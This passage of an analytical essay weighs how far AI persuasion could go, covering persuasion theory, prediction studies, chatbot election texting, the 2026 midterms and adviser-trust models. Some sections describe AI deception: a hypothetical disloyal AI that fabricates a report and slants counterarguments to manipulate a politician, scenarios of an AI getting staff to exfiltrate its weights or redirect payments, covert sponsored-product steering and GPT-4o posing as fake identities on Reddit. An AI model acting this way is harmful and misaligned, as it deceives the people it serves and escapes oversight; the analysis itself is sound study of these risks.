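Rival persuaders can reduce this power. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, find that stories that explain the facts better generally move people's beliefs less. Competing persuaders have to offer stories that fit the facts well, so competition tends to cancel out the facts' effect on people's beliefs. This protects people from being led far astray, but it can also stop them from learning from the facts.

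The theory describes real people only roughly. In a laboratory test of persuasion games, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) found that people responded to the rules broadly as predicted, but not all of them matched the exact predictions. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining where a limit could come from than for estimating it for an ordinary person. The limit depends on the listener as much as on the persuader, and it is tightest for someone who knows how common deception is and who is behind each message.

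### Hard to find, easy to accept

Even if a persuasive message exists, someone has to find it. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard* (Wojtowicz, 2024) analyses how difficult that is. In its model, a persuader has a list of true facts and wants to raise a listener's belief in a claim above a certain level. He can't lie, but he can choose which facts to mention, and he has to work out whether any selection would succeed.

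Choosing which facts to present is difficult because one fact can change what another means. A suspect's fingerprints on a knife look damning until you learn the knife came from his own kitchen. So the persuader can't always judge facts one at a time, and may have to consider combinations. With 20 facts there are about a million possible selections, and with 60 there are more than a billion billion.

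Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. This means you can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be this hard, in which you pick groups from a list so that every item appears in exactly one chosen group. Wojtowicz shows how to rewrite any puzzle of this type as a persuasion problem, so a fast way to find persuasive messages would also solve all these puzzles quickly.

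Mathematical proofs are similar, because following one is usually much easier than discovering it. According to Wojtowicz, this helps explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the facts are public. A juror could in principle have thought of the lawyer's argument herself, but she didn't, and once she hears it she can see that it fits the facts.

This favours an intelligent persuader. A system that was much better at searching could find convincing combinations of public facts that no human had noticed, and its listeners wouldn't need to be as intelligent as the system to accept them. It could persuade them this way without deceiving them about any individual fact.

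There are three reasons not to conclude too much from this result. First, it is about the hardest cases. In some easier cases, every fact clearly points one way or the other, so a persuader only has to mention the favourable ones, and a superintelligence would have little advantage over a competent lawyer. Second, the hardest cases would be hard for a superintelligence too. If the only method is to try every combination, each extra fact doubles the work, so a million times as much computing power makes it possible to handle only about 20 more facts. Third, intelligence should help most in the cases between these extremes, where good shortcuts exist but people don't find them.

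Third, the persuader has to know how the listener would react to each combination, and the listener has to take the facts at face value. Searching well is much less useful to a persuader with a poor model of the listener. And a judge who knows that a prosecutor picks his evidence will wonder what the prosecutor left out.

### How predictable are people?

Social scientists have tested how well they can predict individual lives, and the results are surprisingly poor. In the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers received thousands of pieces of information about a child's first nine years and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth, with interviews about health, money, school and family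 life.

R², the standard measure of accuracy, is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average for everyone. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) reports that the best scores among 160 teams were about 0.23 for material hardship, about 0.19 for grades, and lower for the other four outcomes. Even with a score of 0.23, the typical error is only about 12% smaller than if you guessed the average every time. The best entries were only modestly better than a simple four-variable formula.

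The organisers might have picked six unusually difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes for the children and their families when the children were 15, from honours classes to household income, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex models usually did little better than an extremely simple method.

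Researchers disagree about the reason. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three possibilities: scientists may not understand child development well enough, the data may cover too few people for machine learning to work well, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable. A superintelligence could help with the first and perhaps partly with the second, but not with the third. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) emphasises the long gap between the data and the outcome, when many unrecorded things happen. Even a superintelligence could not tell from a survey of nine-year-olds that a parent will lose a job four years later because a factory closes.

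Surveys may also leave out a lot that a better source would contain. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models could use essays by British people born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Years of private conversations with a chatbot would probably reveal far more about a person than a few essays. The Fragile Families results therefore don't show how predictable people would be to a system with access to such conversations.

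Persuasion also usually requires predicting how someone will respond in the next few minutes, not what her life will be like in six years, and a persuader who guesses wrong can try another approach. Unpredictability is a greater obstacle to a long plan that depends on a particular person doing a particular thing at the right time, especially if the persuader can't talk to that person along the way.

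### Does it help to know the person?

In theory, knowing the listener should help a persuader even if the listener reasons perfectly. Suppose half of all judges convict when they are at least 50% sure of guilt, and the other half when they are at least 75% sure. A prosecutor who can't tell them apart does best by designing every investigation to satisfy the stricter judges, and he wins convictions 40% of the time. If he knows which judge he is facing, he wins 60% of the time with lenient judges and 40% with strict ones, an average of 50%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam likewise conclude that someone who persuades by telling stories does better when he can send each person a private one.

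Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it helps to tailor arguments to a person. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political leanings. Without this information, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the human debaters. With it, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two weren't equally persuasive. But personal data made little difference in the British experiment with 19 models, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for tailoring.

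The British study is better evidence about personalisation because it had far more participants and compared models with and without personal data. Salvi's main result compares a personalised AI with humans, and has large uncertainty. Still, both experiments used the kind of information people put on a form rather than details of their fears, debts and friendships.

The gains from personalisation might be small now and larger later, as persuaders get better at predicting how people will react. Suppose two messages are equally persuasive on average, but the difference between their effects varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 points. A persuader that always knew which message would work better on each person would gain about 2 points more than by sending everyone the same message. If it could predict people's reactions only with an R² of 0.2, similar to the best predictions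 of teenagers' grades, it would gain about 0.9 points.

Suppose it has 100 messages that vary in the same way. The gains rise to about 9 points with perfect prediction and 4 points with the poorer prediction. These numbers are invented, and they assume that people's reactions to different messages are unrelated and follow a bell curve. Real messages about the same policy are probably too similar for reactions to them to be unrelated. But the calculation suggests that a superintelligence could gain more by inventing truly different approaches than by collecting more data about people, and would gain most by doing both.

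### Could words or images work like a hack?

The persuasion discussed so far is the kind people can recognise. The top of the five-level ladder, where an AI could make a listener do anything, would require something else, such as a sequence of words or sounds that triggers an action directly. This idea comes partly from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to fool an AI model. A slightly altered photograph of a vase can look unchanged to people while an image-recognition program identifies it as a cat. If brains have similar weaknesses, a superintelligence might find them.

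There is some evidence that people share a faint version of this weakness. In experiments published in 2023, Google researchers showed people two slightly altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. They had designed one of the alterations to make a computer classify the picture as a cat. People picked that copy more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An earlier Google experiment found that altered pictures could also cause mistakes when people saw them for less than a tenth of a second.

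These experiments show that changes too small to notice can bias what people see, but not that such changes can make anyone do anything. The participants had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, so even a tiny influence could decide their choice, and their answers had no consequences. Someone deciding whether to transfer money has strong reasons for one choice, and a slight bias in perception wouldn't outweigh them. Written words are also harder to alter without the reader noticing, because a changed word is usually visible.

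Flashing lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. But a seizure is a breakdown of the brain's normal activity, which is probably much easier to cause than a particular useful action, such as walking to a door and unlocking it. Scientists have switched seizures on and off in rats by activating chosen neurons, but they had to make those neurons sensitive to light and shine light directly on the brain. Text and speech give an outsider far less control than that.

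An attacker trying to fool an AI model has another advantage over a persuader, who can't copy or reset a person. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate how each small change to the input affects the output, try millions of versions, and reset the model after every failure. An AI could look for weaknesses that many people share by testing inputs on large numbers of them, or on simulated brains if it could build accurate ones. But to find a sequence that worked only on a particular clerk, it would have to experiment on her, and she would remember the failed attempts.

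## Would anyone be listening?

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly skip the first two steps, reaching a person and holding their attention. Researchers recruit participants and pay them to sit through a conversation. Outside the laboratory, people delete texts, hang up, scroll past or never see the message. Even an AI that could win almost any argument would change few minds if almost nobody stayed in the conversation.

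In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, describes persuasiveness as the easy part. Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. Tadepalli likewise says a real canvasser has to get a foot in the door before someone slams it. He adds that people who volunteer to discuss their opinions with a machine may not hold those opinions very strongly, and that experiments let an AI write long paragraphs to someone who trusts it by default.

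The point about weak opinions is partly a guess, since people may join a paid study for the money whatever they believe. But the election experiments fit it fairly well. Chatbots shifted voters' views on the choice of president much less than their views on a Massachusetts proposal about psychedelic drugs, which few people had spent years arguing about.

The same gap helps explain why Linch rates current AI only between the median human and the median professional, despite its wins in laboratory experiments. His broad definition of persuasion includes getting people's attention, which the experiments leave out. He is moderately uncertain about this rating. The small effects he sees in the world could also mean that few people have seriously tried to use AI to persuade.

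### What happens when a chatbot texts voters

In 2026, several American political campaigns sent voters a text message and had a chatbot talk with anyone who answered. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the chatbot, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

Two larger efforts did slightly worse. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs chatbots for campaigns, told CBS that it had sent over 3 million texts. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes how a group called Defend Our Courts texted undecided voters before the April election.

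| Sender | Sent | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 texts | About 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political | Over 3 million texts | Over 35,000 | About 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts | Texts to over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |

Vector has also given a much higher figure. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts. But the firm's totals in the same article, 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, imply about 1%. The firm may have texted many people more than once, or the higher figure may include people who replied only to say "stop".

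None of these campaigns compared the chatbot with human volunteers texting the same kind of voters, so the low rates may have little to do with AI. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told KERA that political texts used to work until campaigns overused them. A voter in Ohio said she sometimes got five a day. Phone calls had gone no better in 2024, when an AI system called almost 1,000 voters in five minutes for an Ohio congressional candidate. The candidate said in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* that nearly all of them hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that called itself an AI volunteer.

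The few who stay can become very involved. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS about a woman who chatted with one of the firm's chatbots for 30 to 45 minutes, knowing it was a digital assistant. She then told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. This is one story from someone who sells the product, but it suggests that once a person is talking, holding their attention may no longer be the main obstacle.

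### From 100,000 texts to a few dozen votes

Marketers call this kind of process a funnel, because fewer people remain at each stage. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 people and gets replies at the rate Parsi reported. That makes 1,700 conversations. Santalucia told CBS that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour, which would leave 170 to 340 people. If the chatbot changes the vote of one in ten of these, an invented figure, the campaign gains:

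100,000 × 0.017 × (0.1 to 0.2) × 0.1 = 17 to 34 votes

The table shows how this result would change if the chatbot became more persuasive, or if more people replied.

| Change | People who reply | People who stay | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,700 | 170 to 340 | 17 to 34 |
| Chatbot twice as persuasive | 1,700 | 170 to 340 | 34 to 68 |
| Chatbot persuades everyone who stays | 1,700 | 170 to 340 | 170 to 340 |
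| Twice as many people reply | 3,400 | 340 to 680 | 34 to 68 |

Doubling the chatbot's persuasive strength would double the number of votes it changes, and so would doubling the reply rate. But persuasive strength has less room to grow, and it has no effect on the 98,300 people who never replied. A chatbot that already persuades one listener in ten can become at most ten times as persuasive, and would then change no more than 340 votes. If everyone replied and stayed, the original chatbot would change 10,000.

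These numbers are rough. Tadepalli presents both rates as results from one campaign, but the 1.7% is from Parsi's campaign and the 10% to 20% is Vector's figure for its conversations in general. An hour-long text exchange may also include a lot of waiting. In the KERA article, Vector's 10% to 20% refers to people who exchange ten or more texts, which might take only a few minutes of attention.

Short conversations can persuade people too, as the election experiments showed with chats of about six minutes. Suppose, generously, that the chatbot was as persuasive as in the laboratory and all 1,700 people who replied moved 10 points on a 100-point scale, roughly what the British experiment with 19 models found. The average shift across the 100,000 people contacted would still be only 0.17 points, an effect almost nobody outside the conversations would notice.

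### Could a smarter system get more replies?

The calculation treats persuasive strength and the reply rate as separate, but getting someone to answer a text takes some persuasion. Campaigns have hardly used AI for this step. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter responds. The 1.7% is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI could win attention if it wrote the first message.

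An AI could also practise this much more easily than it could practise changing beliefs, because a campaign can see who replies without surveying anyone. The rule of thumb for sample sizes applies here as well, with p(1 − p) in place of σ² for a yes-or-no result, where p is the share who reply. Detecting a rise from 1.7% to 2% takes about 30,000 people for each version of the message:

16 × 0.017 × 0.983 / 0.003² ≈ 30,000

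A group that texts 1.1 million people, as Defend Our Courts did, could compare more than thirty opening lines. That might raise the reply rate considerably, but any competent marketing team can run such a test without a superintelligence.

A better opening line helps the first campaign that finds it, but once every campaign has one as good, voters won't have time to answer all the appealing messages they get. They would probably also learn to ignore the new style, as they did the old one. More intelligence can give one persuader a larger share of people's attention, but it can't increase the total by much.

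### What does it cost to persuade one voter?

An AI with enough money could make up for a low reply rate by contacting more people. Simon reports that Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of AI persuasion, including the cost of reaching people, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, a $1 million campaign would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI and 10,000 without it.

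That saving is useful, but small for a technology that writes arguments almost for free. According to a guess in a Bloomberg column, summarised in Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a campaign could run persuasive chatbots for a few weeks on about $50,000 of computing. The column predicts that the difficulty will be getting voters to talk to a chatbot for long. If so, the campaign would spend most of its money on finding listeners.

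Persuasiveness still affects the cost. If the AI became twice as persuasive and each conversation cost the same, the cost per voter would halve, to between $24 and $38. Intelligence and money can partly replace each other, so a system with a large budget could persuade many people even at today's reply rates. Its budget would depend on what its owners give it, or on what it can earn or steal.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

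Most of the money that campaigns spent on AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections went to video. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reports that the group found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 election cycle.

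The true total is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers look for news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI. By October, only 27% of the ads they had identified carried a disclaimer, so they could easily have missed others. Still, AI-made ads were a small part of the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, so the known AI ads accounted for under 3% of it.

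Many of the Republicans who benefited from these ads lost. Strategists and analysts told NHPR that the ads hadn't moved voters much, and the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle thought they were often too absurd. One showed leading left-wing politicians in Greek armour, hiding inside a Trojan horse. A programmer in Texas remembered only that the ads he saw had seemed "so clearly fake". These are impressions, and nobody in the article measured the ads' effects.

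The ads are also weak evidence about the kind of persuasion that works in experiments. In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Wesleyan researchers describe AI uses that range from realistic fake footage of politicians to slight improvements in the picture. Viewers can't ask these ads questions or have their objections answered. If a candidate uses AI to touch up the background of an ordinary commercial and the commercial fails, that is no evidence of how persuasive a chatbot is.

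Tadepalli looks for an effect in the election results. He argues that if AI messages had changed minds, the side that sent most of them should have gained late in the campaign, and polls would have partly missed that gain. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, but it was Democrats who beat their polls. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls had understated the Democrats' margin by about 4 percentage points on average across 27 races for governor and senator.

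But polls can be wrong for many reasons. Pew says it is far too early to know how much of the result came from people changing their minds and how much from who turned out to vote. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) found that good polls had reached a politically representative group of people, and attributes most of the miss to pollsters misjudging which of them would vote. An error like that could hide a small effect of AI in either direction.

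Tadepalli's reasoning would be just as unjustified if applied to chatbots. Parsi is a Democrat, Vector works for Democrats, and Defend Our Courts supported a liberal judge, so if beating the polls were evidence of successful AI persuasion, the Democrats' good results would be evidence that their chatbots worked. Even if one in ten of Vector's 35,000 conversations had changed a vote, that would be 3,500 votes across all its clients' races, far too few to show up in national polling averages.

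Nobody can rerun an election without the AI, so we can't tell whether Republicans would have done even worse without their ads, or better with ordinary ones. A campaign could learn much more by texting a random half of its contact list and then surveying both halves. The midterms are good evidence that chatbots talked with few voters, but very weak evidence about how persuasive those conversations were.

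### Propaganda with no audience

Covert propagandists have fewer scruples than most campaigns, but their results look even worse. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on people who used ChatGPT for influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far such an operation spreads. Many operators got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their posts.

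Such operators already had plenty of text, and a better model would have improved their posts without bringing them readers. This evidence is limited, though, because the first report is more than two years old and OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches. OpenAI can't detect an operator who runs an open model on private computers, and skilled operators are less likely to be noticed anywhere.

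Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He may well be right, but he has no measurement of their effect, and his own experience of social media is a poor guide because the bots people notice are the ones that sound like bots. If a fake account had persuaded him of something, he would probably remember it as a real person.

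### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers tested GPT-4o on users of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum who didn't know they were in a study, and found it more persuasive than nearly all the forum's human users. Linch recounts that it posed as, among others, a rape victim and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because anyone using AI to do serious harm would lie too.

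Reddit threatened legal action when the experiment became public. The university said the findings would not be published, so outside researchers can't properly check them. If the result is roughly right, it shows that AI persuasion can work without payment and in competition with people answering the same post.

The ChangeMyView study doesn't show that AI can win the attention of people who would rather not listen. People who post on ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them and expect to read the replies. The study avoided the attention bottleneck because it took place in one of the few places on the internet where people want someone to change their mind. A superintelligence could also seek out people who are open to persuasion, there or in places such as support groups and advice forums, but they might not be the people it needed to persuade.

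### When people start the conversation

Campaigns have to interrupt people, but users of popular chatbots start the conversation themselves, usually because they want help. About 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week when the Bloomberg column appeared, and many come back every day.

Some of them ask about politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an undecided voter in the Los Angeles mayoral race who wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. She asked Claude, which advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. In a survey by a foundation for political consultants, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026).

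One in five of 100,000 voters is 20,000, nearly twelve times the 1,700 who would answer a campaign's text. People may not follow through on their plans, and only 1% of those surveyed called AI their most credible source of election information. Even so, the comparison shows how much the reply rate depends on who starts the conversation. An assistant with ordinary persuasive ability could influence more voters when they come to it than a highly persuasive one could by texting strangers.

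A campaign can't simply buy these conversations, but it can try to influence what the chatbot reads. When researchers asked chatbots about the Senate race in Georgia, the answers repeatedly drew on the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its pages were detailed and clearly labelled, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. The company that runs a chatbot has far more control, since it can change the model or its instructions for every user at once. If the model had aims of its own, it would already be talking to all of these people.

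An AI that chooses what people see could influence them without a conversation. A system that ranks posts or recommends videos could show one side's best arguments and the other side's worst. Tadepalli deliberately leaves this out because he wants to know whether the results of conversation experiments carry over to the real world. That is reasonable, but his evidence therefore doesn't cover one of the easiest ways for an AI to get attention.

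### Does intelligence bring reach?

An AI system's reach, meaning how many people encounter it and keep paying attention, depends mostly on how people deploy it. The same model could text people as a stranger, serve as a daily assistant or run a news feed, and the size of its audience would vary enormously across these uses even if its intelligence stayed the same. Companies make most deployment decisions, and governments can restrict them.

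Intelligence does help an AI find an audience indirectly, by making it more useful. More people choose a more capable assistant, spend longer with it and let it do more for them, and some become attached to it. A superintelligence that cured diseases or made its users rich would easily find an audience. But it would get that audience by being useful and by having a company release it to the public, and its makers could prevent both by keeping it on an isolated computer.

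For some purposes, an AI would need to influence very few people. A campaign needs thousands of voters, but an AI might need only one engineer to get a copy of its own weights, or one accounts clerk to redirect a payment. If the clerk already uses the AI to sort her invoices, it doesn't have to get past her spam filter or win her attention, because reading what it writes is part of her job.

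## Would people trust it?

When the clerk's invoice assistant tells her that a supplier has changed banks, she still has to decide whether to believe it, based on whether the assistant is likely to know and whether it has any reason to mislead her. Greater intelligence makes an adviser more likely to know the answer, but not more loyal.

### Why listeners discount a biased adviser

Economists study this problem with a model of "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when a well-informed adviser wants something different from the listener, he can in effect tell her only which of several ranges the truth lies in, not where in that range.

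Suppose a roof needs between £0 and £100,000 of work, with every amount equally likely. The builder knows the right amount but wants the owner to spend £10,000 more. If she believed any figure he gave, he would add £10,000 to the true one. Once she learned to subtract £10,000, he would add £20,000, and his exact figures would soon be useless to her.

He can still credibly tell her whether the job is small (under £30,000) or large (over £30,000). Her best response is to spend the midpoint of the range, which is £15,000 or £65,000. If the roof needs exactly £30,000, the builder would like her to spend £40,000, which is halfway between those two amounts, so he doesn't mind which answer he gives. He prefers to say "small" if the roof needs less than £30,000 and "large" if it needs more, so he has no reason to lie.

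The builder's bias, b, is the gap between what the two of them want, as a share of the whole range. Here it is 0.1. In this standard version of the model, the number of distinct messages that the listener can believe is the largest whole number N for which:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the builder can send at most two. When b is 0.25, the left side is exactly 1 for two messages, so the builder can only say the same thing about every roof, which tells the owner nothing. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) shows that a third message requires a bias below 1/12, and a fourth a bias below 1/24. Its formula for the value of advice implies that the owner's typical error is about £29,000 if she gets no useful advice, and about £18,000 if she hears "small" or "large" from a builder with a bias of 0.1.

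In the model, the builder already knows exactly what the roof needs, so more intelligence wouldn't make the owner believe him. Likewise, if people knew that a superintelligence wanted something very different from what they wanted, they would learn nothing from its unsupported claims.

### When nobody knows the bias

The model also assumes that the owner knows b. If she wrongly thinks the builder shares her interests, she believes his figure and overspends by £10,000 every time. People who use an AI system are closer to the position of this mistaken owner, because they can't look up its goals.

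An adviser's bias can also change with the subject. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who gains from running a larger division. When demand looks strong, she has more reason to exaggerate how ready her suppliers are, so headquarters should believe her less. An AI system might share its users' interests when it sorts invoices but have very different interests when they ask whether to give it more access. However, earlier research that Jain and Roy cite found that a listener can sometimes learn more when the adviser's bias stays secret.

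Today's models don't behave like the builder. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the adviser, with biases of up to 0.12. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to get the true number. They hardly ever gave vague answers, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

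The models with the strongest reasoning could be strategically vague when prompted. After the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, they named one of the correct ranges in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the weaker models almost never did. This suggests that more capable systems are better at this kind of strategy, even if they don't yet use it unprompted. A listener who doesn't know the speaker's bias gains little from a transparent exaggeration, because she doesn't know how much to subtract.

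### The adviser who is usually right

People can learn about an adviser's motives from experience. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Advisers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but a disloyal adviser may at some point benefit from using that credibility to deceive.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online post about AI risk, applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that a very capable AI would give such good advice that trusting it would be in your interest almost all the time, so people are wrong to picture a salesman. The danger would lie in the rare answer that the AI had slanted.

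The author imagines a busy politician whose AI tries to convince her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her about the adviser in its usual helpful tone. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent a lot. The AI fabricates a think-tank report that makes his past advice look poor. When she asks for the other side of the argument, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments it can find. She thinks she has several sources, but most of them lead back to the same AI. Levy and her co-authors analysed this mistake.

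According to the post, people who stay suspicious wouldn't be much safer, because checking everything would slow them down and they would lose out to rivals who trusted their AIs. The author claims that an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dismissing a loyal colleague, but not that it could make them believe that 1 + 1 = 3. Getting people to do slightly crazy things is far below the top of the five-level ladder, and a competent human schemer can sometimes manage it.

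The AI's good record should reassure the politician only if somebody has been checking its answers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she initially sees a 10% chance that the AI is disloyal, and thinks a disloyal AI would slant one answer in a hundred. It then gives her 1,000 answers, and nobody catches a slanted one.

- If somebody checks every answer, the record is nearly conclusive. A disloyal AI would get through with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.
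- If somebody checks a random tenth of the answers, a disloyal AI would get through 37% of the time, and her suspicion should fall only to about 4%.
- If a disloyal AI would behave perfectly until the one decision it cared about, the record tells her nothing about its loyalty, and she should still think 10%.

One reader of the post replied that AIs would be in much the same position as human technical advisers, who often have their own agendas, such as exaggerating threats from their own field, or political biases. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, but this hasn't destroyed any democracies. The reader expected AI persuasion to cause problems of similar size, unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to their advisers on nearly everything. The reader also doubted that AI companies would let their models answer freely on the biggest questions,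 such as whether AIs are misaligned.

The author answered that human advisers have been fairly harmless because each could influence only a few decision-makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves. Those decision-makers also asked what an adviser stood to gain and talked to people who disagreed. An AI would be both an adviser and an executive assistant. It would summarise the politician's documents, choose what reached her desk, and do the same for her colleagues. The author wasn't sure the AI would even need to be especially good at persuasion.

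The reader then agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as the author had in mind, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem. That is a good point. A test in which a chatbot argues with strangers for ten minutes would miss this danger, because the politician's trust comes from months of good advice. The comparison with technical advisers is reassuring as long as leaders have rival advisers and can follow their reasoning, but much less so if every adviser uses the same AI.

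### Are people suspicious enough?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are vigilant by default. If our ancestors had believed whatever others told them, liars would have exploited them until listening stopped being worthwhile. So people evolved to check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the speaker is competent, and whether the speaker has a reason to lie. When these checks give no clear answer, people mostly keep the opinion they had. Mercier points out that propaganda has usually done little to persuade unsympathetic audiences. For example, Nazi radio broadcasts increased antisemitism mainly in places where it was already common.

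His argument is strong when applied to strangers who ask for a lot, but weaker for an assistant with a good record, because none of the usual warning signs are present. It is competent, its claims are usually plausible, and nobody can see what it would gain by lying.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether shoppers notice when a chatbot promotes products on someone else's behalf. In the experiment, 2,012 Americans chose an e-book using either a search engine or one of five leading AI models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

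| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

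When the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books, only 22.3% of people reported any bias. In the conversations that ended with a sponsored book, the chatbot had tended to make the alternatives sound worse by adding caveats or describing them flatly. This slant is hard to spot because each caveat may be reasonable. The imaginary politician's AI did something similar when it gave her only weak counterarguments.

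The experiment also shows that chatbots had less influence when they hid their persuasion. If people chose at random, they would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The open chatbot raised this by about 41 percentage points, but the subtle one by only about 21. A more intelligent system might lose less influence by hiding, although all five models in the experiment had about the same effect.

Mercier could fairly reply that nobody needed to be vigilant here. Most people lose very little by reading one popular novel instead of another, and when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, most participants who had planned to keep theirs still did. People would probably be more careful with a mortgage. But Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar weakness when people discussed government policy. In their contests between AI models and human experts, the share of a persuader's claims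 that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

Users who suspect commercial steering can sometimes counter it easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Earlier research found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their operator encouraged them to. A short instruction from the user, such as a request for a comparison table, can largely undo this. The best instruction cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This works because those models still follow the user's instructions, but a system pursuing its own aims could slant the table too.

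### Do labels make people more careful?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Experiments suggest that knowing this does little on its own to make the AI less persuasive.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message about a policy that few people had strong views on. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

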